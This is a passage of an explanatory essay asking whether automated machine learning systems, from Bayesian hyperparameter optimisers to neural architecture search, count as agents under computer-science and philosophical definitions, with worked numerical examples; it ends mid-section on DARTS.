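# Whether automated machine learning systems that design other models count as agents

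## What automated machine learning does, and what "agent" can mean

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes design decisions about other machine learning models. It chooses their training settings, their internal structure, or the whole sequence of steps from raw data to finished model. Engineers have traditionally made these decisions by hand, trying one version after another. An AutoML system runs the trials itself and, in most cases, uses the results to choose the next ones. In classical AutoML, a fixed algorithm searches a range of options that an engineer defined in advance. In some recent systems, a large language model proposes the experiments and writes the code that runs them.

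A system of either kind might be an agent, as a person or a cat is, or it might be a complicated tool. Which it is depends on how the system works, and at least as much on what "agent" means, because computer scientists and philosophers have used the word for very different things.

### The problem that the software solves

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A spam filter, for example, takes the text of an email and returns the probability that the email is spam. Training changes the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers, so a lower loss is better.

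Hyperparameters are choices made before training starts, such as how large a correction the training algorithm makes at each step (the learning rate), how many layers a neural network has, and how heavily to penalise large weights. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters, and a trial consists of training and scoring one configuration. Hyperparameter optimisation is the automated search for a good configuration. Neural architecture search is the same kind of search over the structure of a neural network, meaning its operations, their order, and the connections between them.

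The engineer wants a model that does well on new data. The model's error on new data cannot be computed directly because, as *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) points out, nobody knows the process that generates the data. Engineers therefore usually split the available data in two. Training fits the weights to one part, and the search chooses hyperparameters that minimise a loss on the other part, the validation data. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) describes the validation score as a proxy for the error on new data. The search improves this proxy, and the engineer hopes that the error on new data falls too.

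Written out, the problem has two levels:

$$\min_{c \in C} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(c), c), \qquad \text{where } w^*(c) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, c)$$

Here $c$ is a configuration, $C$ is the set of available configurations, and $w^*(c)$ is the weights that training yields under $c$. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, and the outer problem, on the left, is the search for the configuration whose trained weights perform best on the validation data. *Bilevel Optimization* (2020) gives the same formula, except that both losses are averages over examples and the training loss includes an added penalty controlled by the hyperparameters.

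*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* uses ridge regression as an example, which is simple enough to work through by hand. The model multiplies its input by a weight $w$, and a hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one training example with input 1 and correct answer 2, and one validation example with input 1 and correct answer 1.6. Training minimises $(2-w)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which gives $w^* = 2/(1+\lambda)$. The validation loss is then $(1.6 - w^*)^2$. With no penalty, the weight is 2 and the validation loss is 0.16. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight drops to 1 and the loss rises to 0.36. The best setting is $\lambda = 0.25$, where the weight is 1.6 and the loss is zero.

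*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that weights and hyperparameters should not be minimised over together, even though that would be simpler. In the toy case, a joint search on the training data would always set $\lambda$ to zero, because a penalty can only add to the total. If the search used the validation data instead, it would fit the weight directly to the validation example, leaving no independent check.

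The algebra is rarely possible for real models. The validation loss depends on the hyperparameters only through a run of the training algorithm, and *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* notes that such a run may take hours or days. The options are also awkward to search. A learning rate varies smoothly, the number of layers must be a whole number, and a choice between two training algorithms has no natural order. The software therefore has to learn about the outer problem by trying different settings, and in the basic set-up each try returns a single number.

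### One turn of the loop

Any AutoML system has a search space, a search strategy and an evaluation method. The search space is the set of configurations the system can try. The search strategy is the rule for choosing the next one. The evaluation method scores a configuration, either by fully training the model or by using an estimate that takes less computation.

In the ridge example, suppose the search space is every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the strategy is to try both ends and the middle, then the midpoint between the two best values so far. The system proposes 0, trains the model, and gets a score of 0.16. It then proposes 1, which scores 0.36, and 0.5, which scores about 0.07. The two best values are now 0.5 and 0, so it next proposes 0.25, which scores zero. The system keeps proposing, training, scoring, and updating the record until the budget runs out, then returns the best configuration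 it found.

Search strategies differ mostly in how they use the scores of past trials to choose the next one. Grid search does not use them, because the engineer fixes the whole list of trials at the start. Bayesian optimisation fits a computationally light statistical model to the past scores and uses its predictions to choose the next trial. In both cases, people supply the search space, data, loss, budget and strategy, and the software produces the sequence of trials. Any argument that a classical AutoML system is an agent has to rest on how it produces that sequence.

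### Programs that sense and act

In computer science the bar for agency can be very low. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook of artificial intelligence counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, saw the trouble with this. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, every program is an agent, and the word no longer separates anything from anything. (Russell and Norvig might not have minded. They offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems and did not mean it to sort the world into agents and the rest.)

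Franklin and Graesser compared about ten definitions of an agent then in use and proposed a tighter one. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of "its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request typically fails for the same reasons, while one that monitors and corrects text as the user types might pass.

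An AutoML system fits Franklin and Graesser's definition fairly well. Each configuration it proposes determines the next score it receives, and it continues until the budget runs out. Even grid search arguably does both, although its scores don't affect what it tries next, which suggests that the definition is still loose. The phrase "its own agenda" is also looser than it sounds. Franklin and Graesser explicitly include goals that somebody else designed into the software, so an engineer's choice of loss wouldn't disqualify the system.

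### Acting for reasons

Philosophers have usually required much more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces the prevailing view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who in works of 1957 and 1963 explained action in terms of intentional action. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Acting intentionally means acting for a reason, and a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it.

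The standard theory of action, which grew out of Davidson's work, holds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, both make sense of it and cause it. Many later philosophers add intentions as a separate kind of state, because a settled plan guides conduct in a way that a mere desire does not. The states must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as "the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the theory's most serious problem.

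For software, the harder question is whether it has beliefs and desires at all. Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute them to a system whenever doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require internal states that actually represent a goal and the means to it. Davidson went further and held that such attitudes require language, which would exclude all non-human animals. A program that stores scores and computes a next trial might easily meet Dennett's condition without convincing a realist, even if both agreed on how the program works.

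### Minimal agency

Bacteria are a problem for the standard theory because they seem to do things without believing anything. Its defenders can reply that the theory covers intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most careful account of a simpler kind. It proposes three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a system to be an agent, without appealing to reflection, consciousness or mental representation.

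The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing and repairing its own membrane. A gas in a container does not meet the condition, and neither does a clock, whose parts form a unit only because people use them to tell the time.

Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered defining this by energy, and gave that up because of gliding birds, which let the wind do the work and still steer. They settled on modulation. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which each affects the other:

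$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \; p \in Q$$

In the first two equations, the system and its environment affect each other symmetrically. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions of this interaction, $p$, during some interval $T$. A diver and a man who slips off the same cliff fall in much the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

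The normativity condition requires that the system regulate this interaction by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but no norm regulates them, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten has a norm, the temperature it needs to survive, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food satisfies all three conditions, because its swimming supports the processes that keep it alive.

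Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit their account to living things, though that last example has led some readers to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the account to require metabolism and concludes that artificial systems fall short even of minimal agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues write that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, and that the self-sustaining processes could also be patterns of brain activity, loops of movement and sensation, or social habits. Being made of software therefore does not in itself rule a system out. However, they conclude that systems that only satisfy norms from outside should not serve as models of agency, and their example is optimisation of "an externally fixed function". This poses a serious difficulty for AutoML, because a validation loss that an engineer picked looks like such a function.

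### One thermostat, several verdicts

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when it reads 18 and off again when the room is warm enough. Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent clearly covers it. Franklin and Graesser reluctantly accept it too, as the lowest case their definition admits, with one or two senses, a single action and an absurdly simple control structure.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat fairly clearly fails two of their conditions, individuality and normativity. It does modulate something, since it turns the heating on and off. But it does not produce or maintain itself, and its maker's design and its owner's use are what make it one thing. The norm of 20 degrees belongs to the householder, who is uncomfortable if the room stays cold, while the thermostat is unaffected.

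Under the standard theory, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one thinks beliefs are. Someone who follows Dennett can say that it "wants" 20 degrees and "believes" the room is at 18, and will predict its behavior correctly, though one could predict it just as well by knowing how the switch works. A realist about beliefs will see no reason to call the temperature reading or the switch a belief or a desire.

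In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) used the thermostat as their running example to argue that no verdict on whether a system is an agent is absolute. They recast the three conditions as four, separating having a goal from adapting to pursue it, and claimed that each depends on a prior choice by the observer. An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of outputting 20 degrees", so the observer needs a further principle to rule out such goals as meaningless. A rule that maps each reading to a fixed response changes its output when the reading changes, but the rule itself never changes, so one observer may call it adaptive and another may not.

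Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument also shows less than the title might suggest, because once someone has stated the boundary and the standard of adaptation, whether a given system meets them is a matter of fact. But the warning still applies to AutoML. The "system" could be the search strategy alone, the strategy and the training runs it launches, or both of these and the engineer who picked the loss. A deterministic search strategy is also a fixed rule that maps past scores to the next trial, so the dispute over adaptation applies equally to it.

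The thermostat also helps to separate four questions about any AutoML system. The first is whether it chooses its trials for reasons, meaning that something in it plays the part of a belief about which configuration will do well and a desire for a better score. The second is whether it learns to use the effects of its own choices. The thermostat's switching changes its later readings, but the thermostat never learns this. The third is whether the goal is the system's own or only the engineer's, and minimal agency largely depends on the answer. The fourth is how much the system decides without people. This is a matter of degree, and can range from setting a single number within limits somebody else chose to the choice of what to investigate.

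## How a hyperparameter optimiser chooses its next trial

Two hyperparameter optimisers given the same search space and validation loss will propose different trials because they keep and use different information from earlier ones. These differences also determine whether anything in an optimiser could function as a belief or a desire. Five common methods cover most of the range: random search, Bayesian optimisation, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, CMA-ES and Hyperband.

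### Random search

Random search draws every configuration from a probability distribution that the engineer fixes at the start. In an example from *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, each network architecture on a list is equally likely, and the learning rate is drawn from between 0.00001 and 0.1, with each tenfold range equally likely. The program trains and scores a model with each configuration. It stores the best configuration so far only to return it at the end, and no score affects a later draw.

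Random search can work well even with many hyperparameters, provided that few of them affect the score. If a fraction $p$ of the search space is good enough, the chance that $K$ random draws include at least one good configuration is $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose that three hyperparameters matter, and that each has to fall in a particular half of its range. Then $p$ is 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of success. Adding ten hyperparameters that don't affect the score would leave that number at 23, while a grid with two values per hyperparameter would grow from 8 points to 8,192. Each additional hyperparameter that does matter roughly doubles the number of draws needed.

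Random draws also clump. With two hyperparameters, four draws land in four different quarters of the search space only 3 times in 32. With three, eight draws land in eight different eighths about once in 400 runs. (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* gives 3/32 for three hyperparameters, but its own formula yields that figure for two.) If a run misses a region, the program doesn't detect the gap or steer the next draw towards it.

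### Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process

Bayesian optimisation usually starts with a few random trials and fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to their results. The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any configuration, it returns a predicted mean loss $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures the prediction's uncertainty.

The model predicts losses using a kernel, a formula the engineer picks to measure how similar two configurations are. In the simplest case, there is one past trial with no noise, and the model's starting standard deviation is 1. Suppose that trial's loss was 1 unit better than the model's starting prediction. A new configuration with a similarity of 0.8 to it then gets a predicted loss 0.8 units better than the starting prediction, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. A configuration with a similarity of 0 keeps the starting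 prediction and the standard deviation of 1. With more trials, the model weighs all the past losses together in the same calculation.

An acquisition function turns $m$ and $s$ into a single score for each candidate, and the program trains the candidate with the highest score. Močkus and colleagues introduced the best-known one, expected improvement, in 1978. If $f^*$ is the lowest loss so far and $f$ is the unknown loss of the candidate, then

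$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f^*-f,\,0)\right] = (f^*-m)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^*-m}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density.

Suppose the lowest loss so far is 0.30. Candidate A has a predicted mean of 0.29 and a deviation of 0.01, so $z$ is 1 and

$$\mathrm{EI}_A = 0.01 \times 0.841 + 0.01 \times 0.242 \approx 0.0108$$

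Candidate B has a mean of 0.32 and a deviation of 0.05, so $z$ is −0.4 and

$$\mathrm{EI}_B = -0.02 \times 0.345 + 0.05 \times 0.368 \approx 0.0115$$

The optimiser trains B because its prediction for B is less certain, even though B's predicted loss is higher than both A's and the best result so far. A loss of 0.25 would be only 1.4 standard deviations below B's mean, but four below A's. The formula also counts any result that doesn't improve on the best so far as zero, however bad it is, so the poor results B might well produce do not lower its score.

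After each trial, the program refits the surrogate and ranks the candidates again. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* illustrates this with a single hyperparameter. The surrogate is very uncertain between 7 and 11, and expected improvement peaks at 8.5, so the program tries that value next. The result removes most of that uncertainty, and the peak moves to about 2.7, very close to the true minimum.

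Other acquisition functions strike the balance differently. A rule that always picks the lowest predicted mean tends to get stuck near an early success, while one that always picks the largest deviation wastes trials on poor regions. The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the candidate with the lowest $m - \eta s$, where $\eta$ is a number the engineer sets. In the example above, a setting greater than 0.75 makes the rule pick B, and a lower one makes it pick A.

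*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* compares Bayesian optimisation with random search on two regularisation settings of XGBoost, a popular program for fitting decision trees. Over 50 random seeds, Bayesian optimisation consistently proposed better configurations. But the computation needed to fit its Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials and becomes impractical after a few thousand. Good kernels are also hard to write for categorical settings or for search spaces with many dimensions.

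When trials run in parallel, the optimiser has to pick new ones while others are still running. If it ignored the unfinished trials, it might start several near-copies of the same one. One remedy is to treat the surrogate's prediction for each unfinished trial as its actual result. Another, which its developers call fantasising, draws several possible results for the unfinished trials and averages the acquisition function over them.

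### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A Gaussian process predicts the loss from the configuration, whereas the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which configurations tend to go with good losses. TPE splits the past trials by loss into a better group, for example the best 15%, and a worse group. It fits a probability density to each group, $l(c)$ for the better and $g(c)$ for the worse. Then it draws candidates from $l$ and uses the one with the highest ratio $l(c)/g(c)$ for the next trial.

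Bayes' rule shows why the ratio is a sensible thing to maximise. If $\gamma$ is the share of trials in the better group, the probability that configuration $c$ belongs there is

$$P(\text{better} \mid c) = \frac{\gamma\, l(c)}{\gamma\, l(c) + (1-\gamma)\, g(c)}$$

which rises with $l/g$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.15 and that one candidate has $l=3$ and $g=1.5$, while another has $l=2$ and $g=0.5$. Their ratios are 2 and 4, and their chances of a good result are about 26% and 41%. TPE picks the second, even though past successes lie more densely around the first.

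Bergstra and colleagues, who invented TPE in 2011, described its rule as expected improvement. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, points out that in TPE's set-up this is equivalent to maximising the probability of improvement, which ignores how large the improvement would be. For example, a rule that maximised the probability of beating 0.30 would choose candidate A above, which has an 84% chance, over candidate B, which has a 34% chance. (TPE's own threshold is the edge of the better group, not the single best loss.) Watanabe concludes that TPE leans towards exploitation and tends to search locally.

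TPE copes well with settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the dropout rate of a third layer in a network that may have only two. But its results depend heavily on the user's choices. In Watanabe's test on the Styblinski function, an artificial problem with several valleys, TPE needed about 500 evaluations to find the best region when the better group was a fixed share of all trials, and about 100 when that share shrank as trials accumulated. Some versions also give less weight to older trials in the worse group to keep the search on the region of current interest, at the risk of wasting information from those trials.

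### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) works in generations. It mainly carries forward a bell-shaped distribution over the search space, with a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix, which records the directions in which the bell is wide or narrow. In each generation it draws a set of configurations from this distribution, trains a model with each and ranks them by loss. It then moves the centre to a weighted average of the best configurations and stretches the bell along the directions in which they lay.

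CMA-ES uses only the order of the losses to move the centre of its search. Suppose four draws of a single hyperparameter, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, have losses of 0.35, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) suggests keeping about half the draws, with weights that fall evenly by rank, which here means 2/3 for the best and 1/3 for the runner-up. The centre moves to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 \approx 0.47$. It would have moved to the same place if the best loss had been 0.05 instead of 0.30.

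CMA-ES suits engineers who have many processors and hyperparameters that vary smoothly. In an early application to deep networks, *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a run that trained 15 configurations per generation for an hour each on 15 graphics processors. The best validation error fell from 12% in the first generation to about 10% by the 34th, after 510 trials. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the method on 30 processors and confined it to continuous hyperparameters. They acknowledged that tree-based Bayesian methods do better when the search also covers the network's structure. The covariance matrix estimate also becomes unreliable when generations are small.

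### Hyperband

Hyperband saves time by stopping trials early if they look poor. It relies on a procedure called successive halving. Suppose the program draws 27 random configurations and trains each for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data. It keeps the best nine and trains them to three epochs, then trains the best three of those to nine epochs and the best one to 27. This takes at most 108 epochs, compared with 729 for training all 27 configurations in full.

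Successive halving relies on early scores predicting later ones. A configuration with a low learning rate, for instance, may score poorly after one epoch but best after 27, and the procedure will have discarded it by then. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. The run with the largest starting budget trains every configuration in full, which is random search.

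Hyperband draws new configurations at random and uses scores only to decide which trials to continue, so over a long run its results drift towards those of random search. To avoid this, a hybrid called BO-HB fits a TPE model to the scores at each training budget and draws new configurations from it. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* reproduces a comparison in which BO-HB kept Hyperband's early speed and later performed about as well as TPE.

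### A belief and a desire in the formula

In a Bayesian optimiser, the surrogate is like a belief, and the acquisition function is more like practical reasoning than a desire. Expected improvement, one such function, is the average of $\max(f^*-f,0)$ over the possible losses of a candidate. The surrogate supplies the probabilities, and $\max(f^*-f,0)$ fixes how much each outcome is worth. That term resembles a desire, and the acquisition function combines it with the surrogate's probabilities.

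A belief and a desire should also be able to vary separately, and here they do. If the engineer keeps the predictions for A and B but rewards every improvement equally, regardless of size, the program trains A instead of B. It also trains A if the engineer keeps expected improvement as the criterion but the deviation for B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03. The predictions lead to a trial only through a comparison of the candidates' expected gains, so there is nothing like the accident in Davidson's climber example.

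Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, gives some support for taking this possibility seriously. He assumes that agency comes in several forms, and argues that reinforcement learning systems, which use rewards to learn which actions to take, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also thinks that those that search forward with a model of their environment are capable of something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons.

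A Gaussian-process optimiser does a short version of that forward search. It predicts the result of a training run for each candidate and launches the most promising one. TPE does the same with a cruder prediction, estimating only the relative chance that a candidate will land in the better group. CMA-ES and Hyperband have no model to search forward with, so they do not qualify. But extending Butlin's argument from reinforcement learners to any optimiser is a significant step. Another of his papers, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, ties agency to learning that exploits the effects of outputs on later inputs. This would exclude systems built for bandit problems, where choices do not affect the rewards of later choices.

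Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, sets a condition that fits Bayesian optimisation more directly. He holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and he means the definition to cover artificial systems. Before the optimiser trains B, its surrogate already predicts what would have happened if it had trained A. With fantasising, the program also works out how promising a new trial would be under each of several possible results that have not come in.

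On a plain reading of the condition, a Gaussian-process optimiser passes, because its surrogate predicts the score that would follow from training a configuration, and the optimiser can bring that training about. One could object that the surrogate models a mathematical function and not the effects of acting, since a configuration's loss would be the same whoever trained it, but the score still follows from something the optimiser can do. TPE passes more narrowly. CMA-ES is a harder case, because *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) says that the centre of its distribution can be interpreted as a current estimate of the optimum. That estimate indicates where a good configuration may lie but does not predict how any particular trial would turn out, so CMA-ES fails, as does Hyperband. Random search also fails, because it has neither a prediction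 nor a preference when it chooses a trial.

### Three doubts about the comparison

Expected improvement usually scores a candidate as though the next trial were the last, so the score leaves out the value of anything the result might reveal about neighbouring configurations. Because the optimiser trains B only for the improvement it might bring, it isn't curious in any useful sense. The score counts a result worse than the current best as zero improvement rather than as a loss.

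Some acquisition functions do score trials by the information they would provide. Fabolas, for example, estimates how much each possible trial would reduce uncertainty about which configuration is best, and divides that by the trial's predicted running time. It can therefore choose a short run on a small part of the data for what it will show about training on the full data. In any case, a short horizon seems a weak basis for denying that a system acts for reasons. Someone who reaches for a glass of water because she is thirsty acts for a reason, even if she has planned nothing beyond the first sip.

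A more serious worry is that the designer decided what the numbers stand for. Watanabe notes that scientists use the same kind of optimisation in drug discovery and materials research. If an engineer replaced the validation losses with measurements of a new alloy, the arithmetic would run as before. To a realist about beliefs, this suggests that the surrogate is about neural networks only because its users interpret it that way.

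The objection is weaker against the claim that the optimiser has beliefs than against the claim that it has desires. Scores from actual training runs correct the surrogate when it is wrong, so its predictions are tied to something outside the program, whatever anyone calls them. Nothing comparable corrects the preference for low scores. If the engineer changed one sign, the optimiser would search just as efficiently for the worst possible model, and no training result would count as evidence of a mistake. This is not a problem for followers of Dennett, because a description in terms of beliefs and desires would still predict each trial. A realist, however, can accept that the surrogate represents something and still doubt that the program wants anything.

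Some optimisers can revise parts of the rule by which they choose trials, so the question of agency can't be settled for all optimisers by saying that they lack this ability. A Gaussian-process optimiser can estimate its kernel settings from the data. Some versions start with several acquisition functions and learn during the run which to use, and *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* presents a variant that adjusts CMA-ES's own settings as it goes.

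Each of these revisions follows a higher rule that stays fixed, but people probably cannot revise every rule they reason by either. The more telling limit is that the optimiser in the basic loop cannot detect when its score has stopped being a good guide, because the score is all it has to go on. An engineer who sees that the search has started to overfit the validation data can stop trusting the score.

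### The architecture that an agent needs

Instead of looking for one essential property, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper which they updated in July 2026, describe agency as a profile. They use "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, and they break that architecture down into seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the five optimisers, their list gives roughly these results:

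| Capacity | Random search | Gaussian process | TPE | CMA-ES | Hyperband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing the environment, itself and its options | Options only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Directing resources at a goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving each option an expected value | No | Yes | As a chance of success | No | No |
| Selecting behaviour by value or another criterion | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, among running trials |
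| Planning and self-monitoring | No | No | No | No | Fixed schedule only |
| Learning from results that differ from expectations | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Using the other capacities without outside control | Nothing to use | Within set limits | Within set limits | Within set limits | Within set limits |

A Gaussian process learns in almost exactly Chai and Railton's sense, because it shifts its predictions in proportion to the gap between the predicted loss and the observed loss. TPE refits its two densities to the longer record of trials without comparing the new result with an earlier prediction. CMA-ES also adapts, but it makes no prediction that the result could contradict.

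For Chai and Railton, autonomy means exercising the other six capacities independently. Random search has almost none of those capacities, so it has little autonomy in their sense, even though it can run unattended for a week. It arguably ranks below their most basic example, a motion-sensitive light switch, because the switch at least responds to what happens around it.

The other optimisers can still count as agents even though they cannot plan. Chai and Railton accept a sponge larva as an agent with a low profile, though it cannot plan, because it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. They say much the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. They contrast such systems with image classifiers, which only predict and categorise. A Bayesian optimiser also predicts, but it then uses its predictions to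 choose a training run, starts the run and learns from the result. By their standard, it has about as good a claim to be an agent as the vacuum cleaner. TPE has a slightly weaker claim, and CMA-ES and Hyperband have weaker claims still.

The optimiser's goal comes from outside, but Chai and Railton say the same of most current AI systems, including the ones they regard as agents. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive as they gain better mechanisms for keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. An optimiser does less well on this criterion. A Bayesian optimiser that minimises a single number has no conflicting purposes and no mechanism for reconciling them, so better predictions alone would not make it more agentive on Shea's account.

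## How neural architecture search designs a network

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, treat neural architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimisation, and the loop of trials is much the same. But an architecture search can return an arrangement of parts that no engineer had drawn. It is natural to say that the software designed it, which nobody would say of a learning rate of 0.003, and a designer sounds much more like an agent than an optimiser does. Whether the software counts as a designer depends on how the search arrives at the network and how much people had decided before it started.

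### A controller that learns from rewards

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) starts from the observation that a list of choices can describe a whole network. The paper's image networks consisted of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each layer needs a filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). That makes 64 combinations per layer and about $10^{27}$ for a 15-layer network, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

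A second neural network, the controller, makes these choices one at a time. It gives each option a probability, the program draws an option accordingly, and the result becomes part of the controller's input for the next choice. When the list is complete, the program builds the network, trains it for 50 epochs and measures its accuracy on validation data. The cube of that accuracy is the reward $R$, which the program uses to adjust the controller's weights $\theta$:

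$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The update raises the probability of every choice that went into a network if its reward is above that average, and lowers it if the reward is below. Suppose the controller gives a 3-pixel and a 5-pixel filter a probability of 0.5 each, the program draws the 5-pixel one, and the reward is 0.1 above average. With a step size of 1, the probability of a 5-pixel filter rises to 0.525.

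The rule credits all the choices in a successful network, including any that did harm, so the useful ones stand out only after a great many trials. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for their image task, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the length of the run as two weeks. (Other early systems trained their controllers by Q-learning, as *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes.)

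The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The closest comparable human-designed network misclassified 3.74%, and a variant with an added technique for saving parameters misclassified 3.46%. These figures are now out of date, but the steps behind them still matter for deciding who designed what. Zoph and Le fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and tuned the training settings with a grid search afterwards. The resulting network had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% only after they added 40 filters to each layer.

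Past rewards shape which networks the controller tends to propose, but it stores no estimate of how accurate a particular network would be. The program's only estimate of accuracy is a single average that applies to all networks.

### Mutation and selection

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) uses no controller. Its search program keeps a population of 100 trained networks, whose structures are random at first. In each cycle, the program draws 25 networks at random, copies the structure of the most accurate one, makes a small random change to the copy, trains the result and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest network, regardless of its accuracy. The change, called a mutation, usually replaces one operation with another from a fixed list or connects an operation to a different input.

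The program uses accuracy only to choose a parent. It can draw the same network more than once, so the probability that the best of the 100 is among the 25 is $1-0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. The worst almost never becomes a parent. If the program drew one network instead of 25, every network would be equally likely to become a parent, and the method would become a kind of random search. Mutation ignores past scores and is as likely to spoil a good network as a bad one.

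Real and colleagues compared evolution with a later version of the controller and with random search, running each five times in the same search space. Each run evaluated 20,000 networks and took about seven days on 450 graphics processors. Evolution found good networks sooner than the controller, though the two ended at a similar accuracy. Both did better than random search.

### Sharing weights between candidates

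Both methods train every candidate from scratch, which uses nearly all the computing time. Weight sharing avoids most of this work. As *AutoML* (2019) explains, the program builds one large network and treats every candidate as a part of it.

Li and Talwalkar describe a simple version of weight sharing. For each small batch of training examples, the program picks a random candidate, switches on only that candidate's connections and operations, and updates only the weights they use. After many batches, it can score any candidate with the existing weights. They estimate that evaluating one image network on a graphics processor takes four hours with full training and 0.8 minutes with shared weights. ENAS, a 2018 system with a controller similar to Zoph and Le's, introduced weight sharing. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) reports that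 ENAS cut the computing time for a search from thousands of processor-days to one.

But the scores are much less reliable. Yu and colleagues took small search spaces in which they knew every candidate's true performance, and compared the true ranking with the one that shared weights produced. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.004 for networks that process text and 0.195 for image networks. A tau of 0.195 means that the two rankings agreed on roughly 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) also found that the benefit of weight sharing was inconsistent and rather poor on average, and that evolution was more dependable.

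### Blending the options

DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, does not propose separate candidates at all. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, search for a cell, a small block that they later stack to form the full network. Wherever the cell needs an operation, the program runs all the candidate operations and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o} p_o\,o(x), \qquad p_o=\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

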